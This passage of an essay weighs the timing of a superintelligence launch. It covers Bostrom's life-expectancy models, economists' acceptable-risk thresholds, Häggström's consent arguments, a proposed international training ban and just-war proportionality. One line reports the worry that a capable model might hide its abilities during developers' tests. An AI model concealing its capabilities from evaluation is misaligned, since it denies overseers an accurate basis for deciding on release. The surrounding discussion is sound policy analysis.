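The table gives the waits that Bostrom calculates if research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Each column adds one assumption to those of the column to its left.

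| Risk if launched today | Length of life only | 3% discount rate | Life after launch twice as good | Diminishing value of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

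These waits are short compared with the indefinite ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, but they leave much of the risk in place. In the last column, people whose risk starts at 50 per cent launch when it is still about 21 per cent. All the figures assume the 1 in 40 hazard, so a realistic death rate would lengthen many of the waits.

### A pause once the technology exists

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers could then test the system itself and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again once researchers have solved the easier problems. If so, a pause just before the launch would be more valuable than an equally long delay earlier.

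In one of his scenarios, developers need five years to build the system, and research removes 10 per cent of the risk in each of those years. Research then removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 10 per cent for the next five years and 2 per cent after that. If the risk today is 20 per cent, the best pause lasts just under four months. If it is 50 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 15 per cent.

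In the model, developers who could also shorten the first five years should often do so. With a risk of 20 per cent today, they should build the system as fast as possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than they would have with no speed-up and no pause. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy depends on the burst of safety progress, whose size he assumes rather than estimates from evidence. If the burst were small, developers would have given up years of earlier research for very little. The strategy also requires developers to be able to pause after racing to build the system.

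Bostrom then supposes that nobody knows how risky the system is and that researchers test it as they work. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so a very dangerous system fails most tests, while one with a 10 or 20 per cent risk usually passes. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results justify launching sooner. Developers get these benefits only if they are willing to let a failed test delay the launch.

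Better medicine before the launch would also mean that fewer people would die during a pause. If death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as the system existed, the best pause in this scenario at an initial risk of 50 per cent would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.1. Bostrom thinks that if death rates changed suddenly at that point, they would more likely rise, since nearly finished systems might help people make bioweapons or provoke a war, while new medicines take years to test and distribute.

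### Who would gain from an earlier launch

Individuals can differ greatly from the average. The old and the sick may die during a delay, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose, so Bostrom concludes that both groups should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

Under the launch condition, the gap can be wide. Suppose a woman of eighty has an illness that gives her a 30 per cent chance of dying each year, and research removes risk at a rate of 0.1. If she cares only about how long she lives, she should want to launch at any risk below about 75 per cent. Her healthy grandson of twenty already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after the launch. For now, waiting does not shorten his expected life, so he should want to wait as long as research can still reduce the risk, though he would become less patient as he aged.

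The grandson might still favour an early launch if he expected it to make his life better. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a life twice as good, he should accept a risk of about 12 per cent. But he would then be accepting it mainly for a better life rather than to avoid death, so the comparison with urgent surgery no longer fits him well.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many theories of social policy do, would favour an earlier launch. Poor people have less to lose and tend to have fewer years left, even though poor countries have younger populations. The sick and the old cannot wait for better odds. Bostrom answers the objection that the old have already had their share of life with an example. Two people, aged ten and twenty, will both die at thirty unless they get a drug that would let them live to fifty, and there is only one dose. The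 ten-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time.

A different view is that a life is full at about seventy and that further years add little. If so, a cure would do little for the old, while a catastrophe would still take many valuable years from the young, so the best date to launch superintelligence would be considerably later. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study suggesting that very old people value extra time highly even when they are ill. More than two-thirds of the hospital patients in the study, all aged eighty or over, would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

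An earlier launch would expose a grandson to a risk of death mostly for his grandmother's benefit, so the interests of the old should not necessarily decide the date. By McMahan's test for an expected beneficiary, the grandson is closer to a bystander than to a patient. Bostrom notes that grandparents love their grandchildren and might prefer to wait for their sake, but that the young also love their parents and grandparents. He thinks these effects may roughly cancel out.

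### The fast launch and the next safer option

The 97 per cent threshold comes from comparing launching with never launching. The necessity condition requires comparing launching with the next safer option, which might be to launch a few years later, and a delayed launch would still bring much of the benefit.

Suppose the risk today is 20 per cent and research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. On Bostrom's assumptions, without discounting, launching now would give people an average of 1,120 more years of life, compared with 40 if nobody ever launched. Launching in ten years, when the risk would be about 7 per cent, would give them about 1,023. Launching now would therefore give people 1,080 more years than never launching, but only about 97 more than waiting a decade.

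Even that advantage depends on the inflated death rate. With today's rate of 0.75 per cent, the ten-year delay gives an average of about 1,218 years, 98 more than launching now. Ageing would reduce this gain somewhat but not eliminate it. In this example, people who care only about their own length of life should prefer the slower path, because the extra 13 percentage points of risk would kill more of them, on average, than the delay would.

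Bostrom's timing models account for the slower path, since they compare launch dates. But the 97 per cent figure counts mainly against a permanent ban, and against a temporary one, such as a ten-year delay, only to the extent that it might become permanent.

Bostrom takes that danger seriously. He warns that a pause could also push development into secret or military projects, or into countries that take less care. Computing power might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous leap afterwards. He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it would end when a rival caught up. But he thinks any such lead is only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but be harder to lift. An international ban might stop rivals from carrying on, but enforcing it would require a powerful system of control.

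One critic, commenting on Bostrom's LessWrong post of the paper, replied that several of these are dangers of failed pauses rather than successful ones. That is true, but a government deciding whether to pause has to consider how likely the pause is to fail. Bostrom does not estimate the likelihood of any of these failures. He also acknowledges that an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could do some good, for example by attracting more money to safety research.

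### Objections and replies

Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that people want more than extra years of life. They may also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to understand the world they live in. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for parents favours an earlier one. He added that AI might explain the world better than anyone can now, and that he had left the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis. This last reply concedes a good deal, because even a view that counts only existing people has a reason to include that wish. Some people alive now want humanity to outlast them, and extinction would frustrate that wish.

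Kulveit also complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's say. In the models, a planner picks the date that maximises everyone's expected years. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the odds, and that one can study the effects of a launch without settling who should decide on it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but people who objected to a launch could not opt out of its risks the way a heart patient can refuse an operation.

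The models also assume that everyone who survives will receive the treatments. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received them, as another critic imagined, average remaining life would rise by only a few hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. If instead one person in ten lived for 1,400 years and everyone else for 40, the average would be 176 years and the go/no-go threshold would still be 77 per cent. Nine people in ten would face that risk for no gain in lifespan. The paper acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but sets aside the question of who would benefit.

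Some critics doubted the assumption that ageing will remain untreated without superintelligence, pointing to ordinary medical research, more limited AI, and cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. One complained that the paper models a medical breakthrough without estimating how likely it is. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He noted that very few people choose cryonics and that longevity research has been slow so far, though AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrives. His models do not determine how fast cures would arrive with or without superintelligence, which is an empirical question.

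Failure could also mean something other than death. One critic feared that whoever controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. Some chance of that outcome would make a launch less attractive than the formula implies. But Bostrom says a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. The tolerable chance of building such a system could therefore be higher than 97 per cent.

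A more basic objection concerns Bostrom's claim that the risk in his formula can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A critic inferred that the simple model would approve of killing just under 97 per cent of humanity if the survivors could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable, only that launching at any lower risk would increase life expectancy on his assumptions. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would leave some people with far longer lives than others.

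Both replies are reasonable, but they confirm that an increase in average lifespan cannot justify a launch by itself. The distinction between killing by lottery and allowing progress is also a better defense for a government that declines to intervene than for a developer, because the developer would be doing harm if its system malfunctioned.

Bostrom thinks the person-affecting view may deserve some weight alongside other views, and that it is useful to work out what each view implies. He told critics that he would not argue that it is the correct stance or "the one I would all-things-considered endorse". The paper states that its models do not, on their own, support any particular policy. In 2003, he argued from an impersonal view, which also values possible future lives, that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

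Even a little concern for future generations would change the recommended dates considerably. One critic recalculated Bostrom's basic timing model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and research removing 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait rose from eight months to eleven years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6 per cent. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. The calculation keeps the model's exaggerated death rate, so it probably overstates the sacrifice. At today's death rate, a wait of about eleven years would be best even for people who care only about their own lifespans.

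## The case that the gains from AI can wait

Bostrom's 2026 models leave out possible future generations, and counting them makes the case for waiting much stronger. Some economists also find that only small risks are worth taking for faster growth. Opponents of the AI race object that companies are risking other people's lives without asking them.

### Years of delay and points of risk

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent case for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers around each star could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason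 to hurry.

Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, starting ten million years late would mean losing 1 per cent of that time, which is as bad as a 1 per cent chance of never starting. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he held that removing one percentage point of existential risk is worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

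This exchange rate depends on giving distant lives the same weight as present ones. Bostrom thought his conclusion could survive some discounting of the future, but the rates economists use would change it completely. One percentage point of risk is worth a delay of only about four months at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and only about ten years at 0.1 per cent.

The main objection is that Bostrom's calculation counts people who may never exist. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to miss the lives that would have followed. A patient who dies during a pause is a real person with a complaint, and it is hard to tell her that she must die so that trillions of other people can exist. Bostrom took this view seriously in 2003, writing that for someone who holds it, extinction would mainly cut about 40 years from each existing life, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease.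 Living people would also have a reason to want advanced technology soon if they had even a small chance of surviving to benefit from it.

But ignoring possible people altogether has results that few people could accept. Today's policies affect who meets whom and which children they have, so different policies would lead to different people being alive in two centuries. Bostrom notes that a person-affecting view gives no general reason to care about such effects. On that view, a policy that filled the twenty-third century with misery would be no worse, as far as its inhabitants were concerned, than one that filled it with happiness.

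The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants the leading companies to stop, has a different worry about the argument. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) points out that on Bostrom's largest estimates of the future population, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of catastrophe would mean losing trillions of lives on average. Crossing a street probably has a greater chance than that of setting off a global disaster. Häggström now considers future generations an impractical detour in the debate, since AI might kill people alive now. The impersonal view is still a reason for patience, but it is a poor guide to how much, because weighing risks this way would stop people from crossing the street.

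### Why extra income matters less and less

Economists have an argument for caution that does not depend on the distant future. They imagine a social planner who wants to maximise everyone's total well-being over time and must choose between ordinary economic growth and a gamble in which AI either makes growth much faster or kills everyone. Let *W*₀ be total well-being with ordinary growth and *W*₁ total well-being if the gamble succeeds. The planner should accept an extinction risk of *x* only if (1 − *x*) × *W*₁ is greater than *W*₀, so *x* must be below 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁.

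How much the forgone gains from AI should count depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. For any value above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however much consumption grows.

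In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use a coefficient of 1.5, in line with most estimates. They assume that AI would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, and they discount the future at 3 per cent. On these assumptions, the planner should accept a one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28 per cent. The limit falls to about 0.001 per cent if the coefficient is 2, and rises to 45 per cent if it is 1, which means that well-being has no ceiling.

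The 0.28 per cent figure also depends on how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner treat life at subsistence as no better than death, and their thresholds imply that people now consume about 47,000 times as much as they need to subsist. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would cost less than a dollar a year. That is hard to believe. If it were true, people would already have more than 99 per cent of the greatest possible well-being, and AI could add almost nothing.

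Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from the value people put on their lives. A typical American figure is $10 million for someone with 40 years left, or about $250,000 a year, which is roughly six times annual consumption per person. In Growiec and Prettner's main case, a year of life is worth about 430 times annual consumption. If Jones's figure of six replaced theirs, with everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent.

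Jones's own results are cautious too, though less extreme. He assumes that AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. The planner should then accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent if the coefficient is 2, and up to 1.9 per cent if it is 3. Even infinite consumption, available immediately, would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent with a coefficient of 2. On Jones's scale, a year of life is now worth 6 units and can never be worth more than 7, so a person who would otherwise stay at today's income should risk at most one chance in seven to reach the ceiling. But as in defence, the riskier option counts only for what it adds to the safer one. Ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling without AI, so the acceptable risk halves to one in fourteen.

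In a simpler model, Jones asks how long society should keep using an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but might end the world at any time. It should continue as long as the annual risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, is less than the growth rate. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, society should stop at once, because a year of life is already worth six times annual consumption, and 2 per cent times six is more than 10 per cent. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. With a coefficient of 2, that takes four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 1, it takes 40 years and makes people 55 times richer, with a one in three chance of extinction.

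The best objection to these models is that an average American is rich by world standards. Jones observes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra income helps them more. With a coefficient of 2, an average American should accept an annual risk of at most 1.7 per cent for 10 per cent growth, but someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4 per cent. Most people in the world consume even less, so a planner who used American incomes would be too cautious on their behalf, provided that they would receive the extra income.

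### How longer lives raise the acceptable risk

The acceptable risk is much higher if AI would also extend life. Jones calculates that if AI halved the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra income makes each year only slightly better for people who are already well off, but a second century of life could be as good as the first. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units".

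If the planner also gives the future almost full weight, the limit rises above 90 per cent. That result depends partly on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. He also gives an example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, in which doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. The same calculation with Bostrom's lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years gives 97 per cent.

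The table shows that the assumptions account for most of the disagreement. The fifth and sixth rows use Bostrom's death rates in Jones's model, first with Jones's discount rate and then without it.

| Model | What AI would bring | Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, coefficient of 1.5 | 30% growth | 3% | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner, coefficient of 1 | 30% growth | 3% | 45% |
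| Jones, coefficient of 2 | 10% growth | 1% | 4.9% |
| Jones, coefficient of 2 | 10% growth, death rate halved | 1% | 29% |
| Jones, with Bostrom's death rates | 10% growth, death rate cut from 2.5% to 0.07% | 1% | 72% |
| Jones, with Bostrom's death rates | 10% growth, death rate cut from 2.5% to 0.07% | None | 97% |
| Bostrom | Life expectancy raised from 40 to 1,400 years | None | 97% |

The economists and Bostrom disagree mainly about what AI would do for medicine. If AI would make people richer but not longer-lived, even a 10 per cent risk is hard to justify for people with average American incomes. If it would soon cure ageing, a much larger risk could be worth taking for those who would otherwise die of old age.

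Growiec and Prettner agree that lower mortality would favour the gamble. They reply that AI could also create new dangers, such as deadly pathogens, and that the extinction risk from AI is far larger than the risk from asteroids, nuclear war and other causes that AI might reduce. This reply concerns threats to the whole species, but most of the lives in Bostrom's calculation belong to people who would otherwise die of ordinary diseases.

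The limits in the table, including Bostrom's 97 per cent, come from comparing AI now with no AI at all. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while the risk can still be lowered. He adds that many people think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Adopting that view would lower every limit.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Society could also keep developing AI and give up income to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, faced with a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and another 1 per cent chance fifty years later, the planner should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks. This assumes a coefficient of 1, the value at which the planner would accept a 45 per cent risk rather than never have AI. The two results are consistent because a planner who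 expects such large gains from AI would also give up a lot of consumption to avoid losing them.

With 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate, the same planner would postpone AI for about eight years to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, and for about nine months to remove a 1 per cent risk. These delays are much shorter than Bostrom's ten million years, but they assume conditions very favourable to AI.

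Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion while counting only people now alive. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. His main case assumes that the extinction risk over ten years is 1 per cent, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. Across a range of assumptions, the best level of spending averages more than 8 per cent of GDP, and in most cases at least 1 per cent is justified. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent from Covid-19, though Jones does not claim that this was the right amount.

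This argument is harder to resist than the case for a halt, since it does not depend on future generations and patients would still get their cures. Its weakness is that nobody knows how much the spending would reduce the risk. Jones finds that spending nothing can be best if the risk is low and the spending ineffective. The argument supports a delay only if safety research needs time as well as money.

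### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström asks readers to imagine being in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to rise for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would refuse. He compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding, in August 2025, whether to release GPT-5. The cases differ in that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, the possible gains and losses from AI are far larger, and Altman, unlike the driver, has asked almost nobody for permission. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger reason for restraint.

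The difference in scale does not clearly favour restraint, because the gains grow along with the losses. Jumping the bridge is obviously wrong because it saves only five minutes. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were on the other side, the others might well accept a 1 per cent risk to get her there sooner. Bostrom's comparison with surgery implies that everyone in the car is gravely ill. Which comparison fits depends on the AI system, since a slightly better chatbot is more like saving five minutes and a cure for ageing is more like reaching the hospital sooner.

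OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed. That is weak evidence about the risk, because the same outcome was likely whether the risk was one in a hundred or one in a million.

Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter. He is less sure that the same is true of a one in a million chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, because philosophers disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction from AI that they would accept. Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no figure for himself, but he thinks the current risk is at least 10 per cent and far above what he would accept.

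He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every new model from every company carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2 per cent would mean limiting the risk from each to about 0.06 per cent.

A developer could reply that the risks of successive releases are not independent, since a model only slightly more capable than one that has proved safe is probably safe too. That is a good reason to expect the total risk to grow more slowly. But each release adds only the benefits of its improvement over the previous model, so a 2 per cent risk that might be worth taking for everything AI could ever bring is much too high for one upgrade.

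Häggström thinks developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that their current tests cannot show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will face, and a capable model might hide its abilities while developers test it. If he is right, uncertainty about the risk counts against release. Bostrom could object that uncertainty about the benefits of waiting should also count against waiting, since people die in the meantime.

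### Who must agree

The passengers in the taxi can refuse. Häggström considers extending the medical rule of informed consent to AI but finds that it does not fit, because almost no large engineering project could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because people could not opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he says that companies should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

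A majority cannot fully replace individual consent. If two passengers voted to jump the bridge, the third could still complain that they had risked her life. A healthy majority could also vote for a delay during which a sick minority would die. Häggström could answer that a lack of consent usually favours doing nothing, since a surgeon does not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the disease will kill him. But the surgeon withholds the operation only from the patient who refused it, while a halt to AI would also deny a cure to patients who wanted to take the risk.

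Häggström's essay also criticises Bostrom's 2026 paper for leaving out concern for future generations. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he rejects overriding their refusal for their own good as paternalism. He offers no survey to support his doubt, and people's first reaction to such an unfamiliar offer might change once they heard the case for it, as a patient might accept a dangerous operation only after hearing the diagnosis. But if people still refused, a higher average life expectancy would not show that the gamble was what they wanted.

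Häggström also accuses Bostrom of using the person-affecting view as a shield that lets him disown the policies his calculations favour, while politicians and AI executives may act on them. The accusation is partly unfair, since Bostrom published the impersonal argument in 2003 and a paper can reasonably examine one view at a time. The worry about how powerful people might use the paper is more reasonable, because a reader who remembers only the 97 per cent figure would miss most of the paper's qualifications.

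### What a treaty would give up

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training any new AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Some companies had already exceeded the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models and building narrow systems, such as self-driving cars.

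The treaty would also restrict research. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in five years developers could match a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations using only about 4 × 10²¹, too few to require approval. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a halt last.

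Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have other drawbacks. It would mean forgoing beneficial AI capabilities, giving up the American lead, and hurting industry and financial markets. Inspections might leak sensitive information, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and governments take strict precautions against much smaller risks, such as those of nuclear power.

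But a 10 per cent risk could justify a five-year halt without justifying a fifty-year one. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, although it might not be enough. Suppose that five years would cut the risk from 10 to 5 per cent. Another 45 years could then remove at most 5 more percentage points, while delaying the benefits nine times as long as the first five years. The extra years might still be worth it, but they would need a separate justification, and Scher and colleagues do not estimate the benefits people would lose.

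They answer that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, so the treaty should allow a long halt that leaders could end early. They suggest ending it once researchers have spent years successfully solving safety problems and broadly agree that their methods work. Leaders might also wait for solutions to mass unemployment or the concentration of power. Those are serious problems, but withholding a cure from dying patients to prevent unemployment is much harder to defend than withholding it to prevent extinction.

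Secret projects endanger any pause, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh this danger against that of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

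## Which forgone benefits count and whether small ones add up

Bostrom and the economists add up longer lives, higher incomes and every other gain from AI, and ask whether the total outweighs the risk. Philosophers who write about defence and war often reject this approach, because they think that some benefits cannot help to justify killing people and that small benefits to many people may never outweigh one person's death. If they are right, only some of the gains forgone on a slower path can help to justify taking the faster one.

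### Interrupted Rescue

In a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Interrupted Rescue, Amanda attacks Valerie's finger and so threatens to stop Valerie from saving Billy. The lost opportunity to save him clearly matters. The encyclopedia suggests that whether Amanda could even be liable to be killed depends partly on whether people who prevent a rescue are liable to as much harm as people who kill.

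McMahan (2014) argues in *Proportionality and Just Cause* that when an attacker's liability justifies harming her, the harm can be weighed only against wrongful harms she is responsible for, and that nobody is responsible for a risk she could not reasonably foresee. If Amanda can see Billy drowning and Valerie wading towards him, his life plausibly counts in deciding how much force Amanda is liable to. If Billy is out of sight, she is liable only to the force that would be proportionate for saving a finger.

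Valerie might still be allowed to go further, because McMahan also accepts "combined" justifications, in which liability justifies part of a harm and the lesser evil justifies the rest. Suppose an ignorant Amanda is liable to a broken arm, but Valerie can stop her only by inflicting an injury that will make her lose the arm. The additional harm of losing the arm rather than breaking it is much less bad than Billy's death, so it could be the lesser evil. A combined justification could not extend to killing Amanda, because her death would be nearly as bad as Billy's even after subtracting the harm of a broken arm, and a lesser-evil justification requires a larger difference.

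Kaila Draper, who discusses a similar case, argues that doing harm is harder to justify than enabling someone else to do it. The Encyclopedia points out that someone can accept this distinction and still hold that direct and indirect threateners are equally liable when neither has any justification. Amanda has no justification, so the distinction doesn't necessarily make her less liable for stopping Billy's rescue than she would be for drowning him herself.

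A defender can also lose an opportunity by choosing to fight, and then the loss counts against the harmful option. In McMahan's *Proportionate Defense*, a state can afford either a humanitarian war that will save 10,000 people from being killed or a campaign against a disease that will save 100,000. McMahan does not think this makes the war disproportionate or unnecessary. On his account, proportionality depends only on what the war would cause, and necessity depends only on how the war compares with other ways of achieving the same end. But he thinks the war may still be wrong because the state should save the additional 90,000 people.

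The political philosopher Kieran Oberman thinks some lost opportunities belong in the proportionality calculation. In an example from *War and poverty* (Oberman 2017), a neighbour has seized a worthless strip of a country's land. Recovering it with old equipment would kill a thousand citizens, which is too many. The ministers propose buying modern weapons, which would make the war almost bloodless but use up the money for famine relief, and a million people would starve. If a thousand deaths are excessive, a million must be too.

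Oberman concludes that a forgone good counts against a war only when the state had a duty to provide it. Food for the starving citizens counts because they were entitled to it. A rich country that goes to war might instead have bought everyone in the world a new television, but nobody would hold that against the war, since nobody was entitled to one.

This test works less well for Valerie. If saving Billy means running into a burning house, she has no duty to do it. But Billy would still die as a result of Amanda's attack, and it would be strange if Valerie had to ignore his death because rescuing him would have been heroic. Whether someone has a duty to provide a good matters when she is deciding whether to provide it, but not when someone else stops her from doing so. For the same reason, a government that stopped a willing developer could not dismiss the lost cures because nobody had a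 duty to provide them.

### Goods that cannot justify war

The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) that many real benefits of war do nothing to justify it. Bored soldiers may enjoy combat, and the suffering may inspire great art. War can also end a recession, as the Second World War ended the Depression. But an otherwise disproportionate war cannot become proportionate "because it will boost GDP".

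The goods that count are mainly those that give a state a just cause, such as stopping aggression or genocide. Hurka adds some that could not justify starting a war but can support one that already has a just cause. He thinks most people would not have accepted a war fought only to free Afghan women from the Taliban, but that once the Taliban had harboured terrorists, freeing the women became a further reason to fight.

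Economic benefits sometimes count as well, depending on how they arise. Hurka imagines that Saddam Hussein had conquered both Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and driven up the price of oil. Preventing the damage to the world economy would have strengthened the case for war, because that benefit would have come from ending the occupation, which was the just cause. Hurka excludes the benefit when military spending revives an economy, because it comes only from the means of fighting. But he counts economic harms fully against a war however they arise.

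McMahan thinks Hurka's exclusion of economic benefits is too broad. If American entry into the Second World War had been certain to make some Americans poorer and others much richer, the government would have had to count the losses. McMahan sees no reason why it could not have weighed the larger gains against them. But he accepts that some benefits may have no weight against certain kinds of harm. A natural compromise is that economic gains can outweigh economic losses but not deaths.

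McMahan's rule about liability also explains why the limit is strictest for harm to attackers. No enemy soldier is responsible for an ordinary recession, but Saddam's forces would have been partly responsible for the higher oil price. This explanation does not cover bystanders, and McMahan sees no reason why only the goods that make up the just cause could justify harming them.

### Sorting the gains from AI

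Hurka's rule would exclude too many benefits if it applied directly to AI. Disease is not aggression or a violation of rights, so curing it would not be a just cause, and the rule would not count the millions of patients saved. But the people endangered by AI are bystanders, so endangering them would need a lesser-evil justification, which does not require anyone to have acted wrongly. In the trolley problem, for example, it doesn't matter whether a villain released the trolley or its brakes failed.

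Oberman's method for describing the aim of a war is more useful here. He asks whether a feature of the aim is important enough that it could be worth waging war for. A state might fight to recover its territory, but not to recover it courageously, so a negotiated return would achieve the aim even if the state had no chance to show courage. For AI, the corresponding question is whether a benefit is important enough that it could be worth causing deaths to obtain.

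Cures for fatal diseases clearly pass this test, since a person may divert a trolley toward one person to save enough others. Treatments for blindness, dementia and severe chronic pain also pass, although more people would have to benefit to justify a death. Treatments for baldness do not pass, so the medical benefits of AI need to be sorted by what they would do for patients.

Extra income for people who are already comfortable looks like the wartime economic stimulus that Hurka excludes. Few people would accept a policy certain to kill a thousand strangers even if it raised everyone else's salary by a tenth. Hurka's causal rule would also exclude growth from building data centres, because that growth would come from the means of developing AI, just as wartime growth comes from arms production. Growth from curing people who were too ill to work could count, because it would come from a benefit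 of AI rather than from the means of developing it.

Growth that lifts people out of severe poverty is different because it can save lives. Oberman cites an estimate that poverty accounts for 4.5 per cent of deaths in the United States. He describes the aim of a humanitarian war as protecting people's "lives and basic wellbeing". Food, clean water and basic medicine fall within that aim. Most philosophers of distributive justice think states have a duty to relieve poverty, so this kind of growth also meets Oberman's duty test.

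Poverty also shows a weakness in Hurka's causal rule. If a data centre brings jobs to a town where children are malnourished, the rule excludes that benefit because it comes from the means of developing AI, yet it is hard to believe that feeding the children counts for nothing. The rule makes more sense for goods of moderate importance. Whether the growth reaches poor people matters more, since average income could rise with almost all of the gain going to people who already have enough.

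Scientific knowledge is harder to sort because it has two kinds of value. Learning how a parasite resists drugs may lead to a cure, in which case it counts because it helps save lives. The answer to an old question in cosmology is valuable for its own sake, as great art is, and Hurka's view of art suggests that learning it could not justify killing anyone. Even if understanding the universe is among the best things people do, a physicist may not divert a trolley towards a workman to learn the answer a year earlier.

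### Saving different people from different threats

Even saving lives may not justify a risk if there is a safer way to save as many. In *Killing and Rescuing* (2020), Oberman argues that killing to save people can be unnecessary if we could peacefully rescue other people instead, or rescue people from a different threat.

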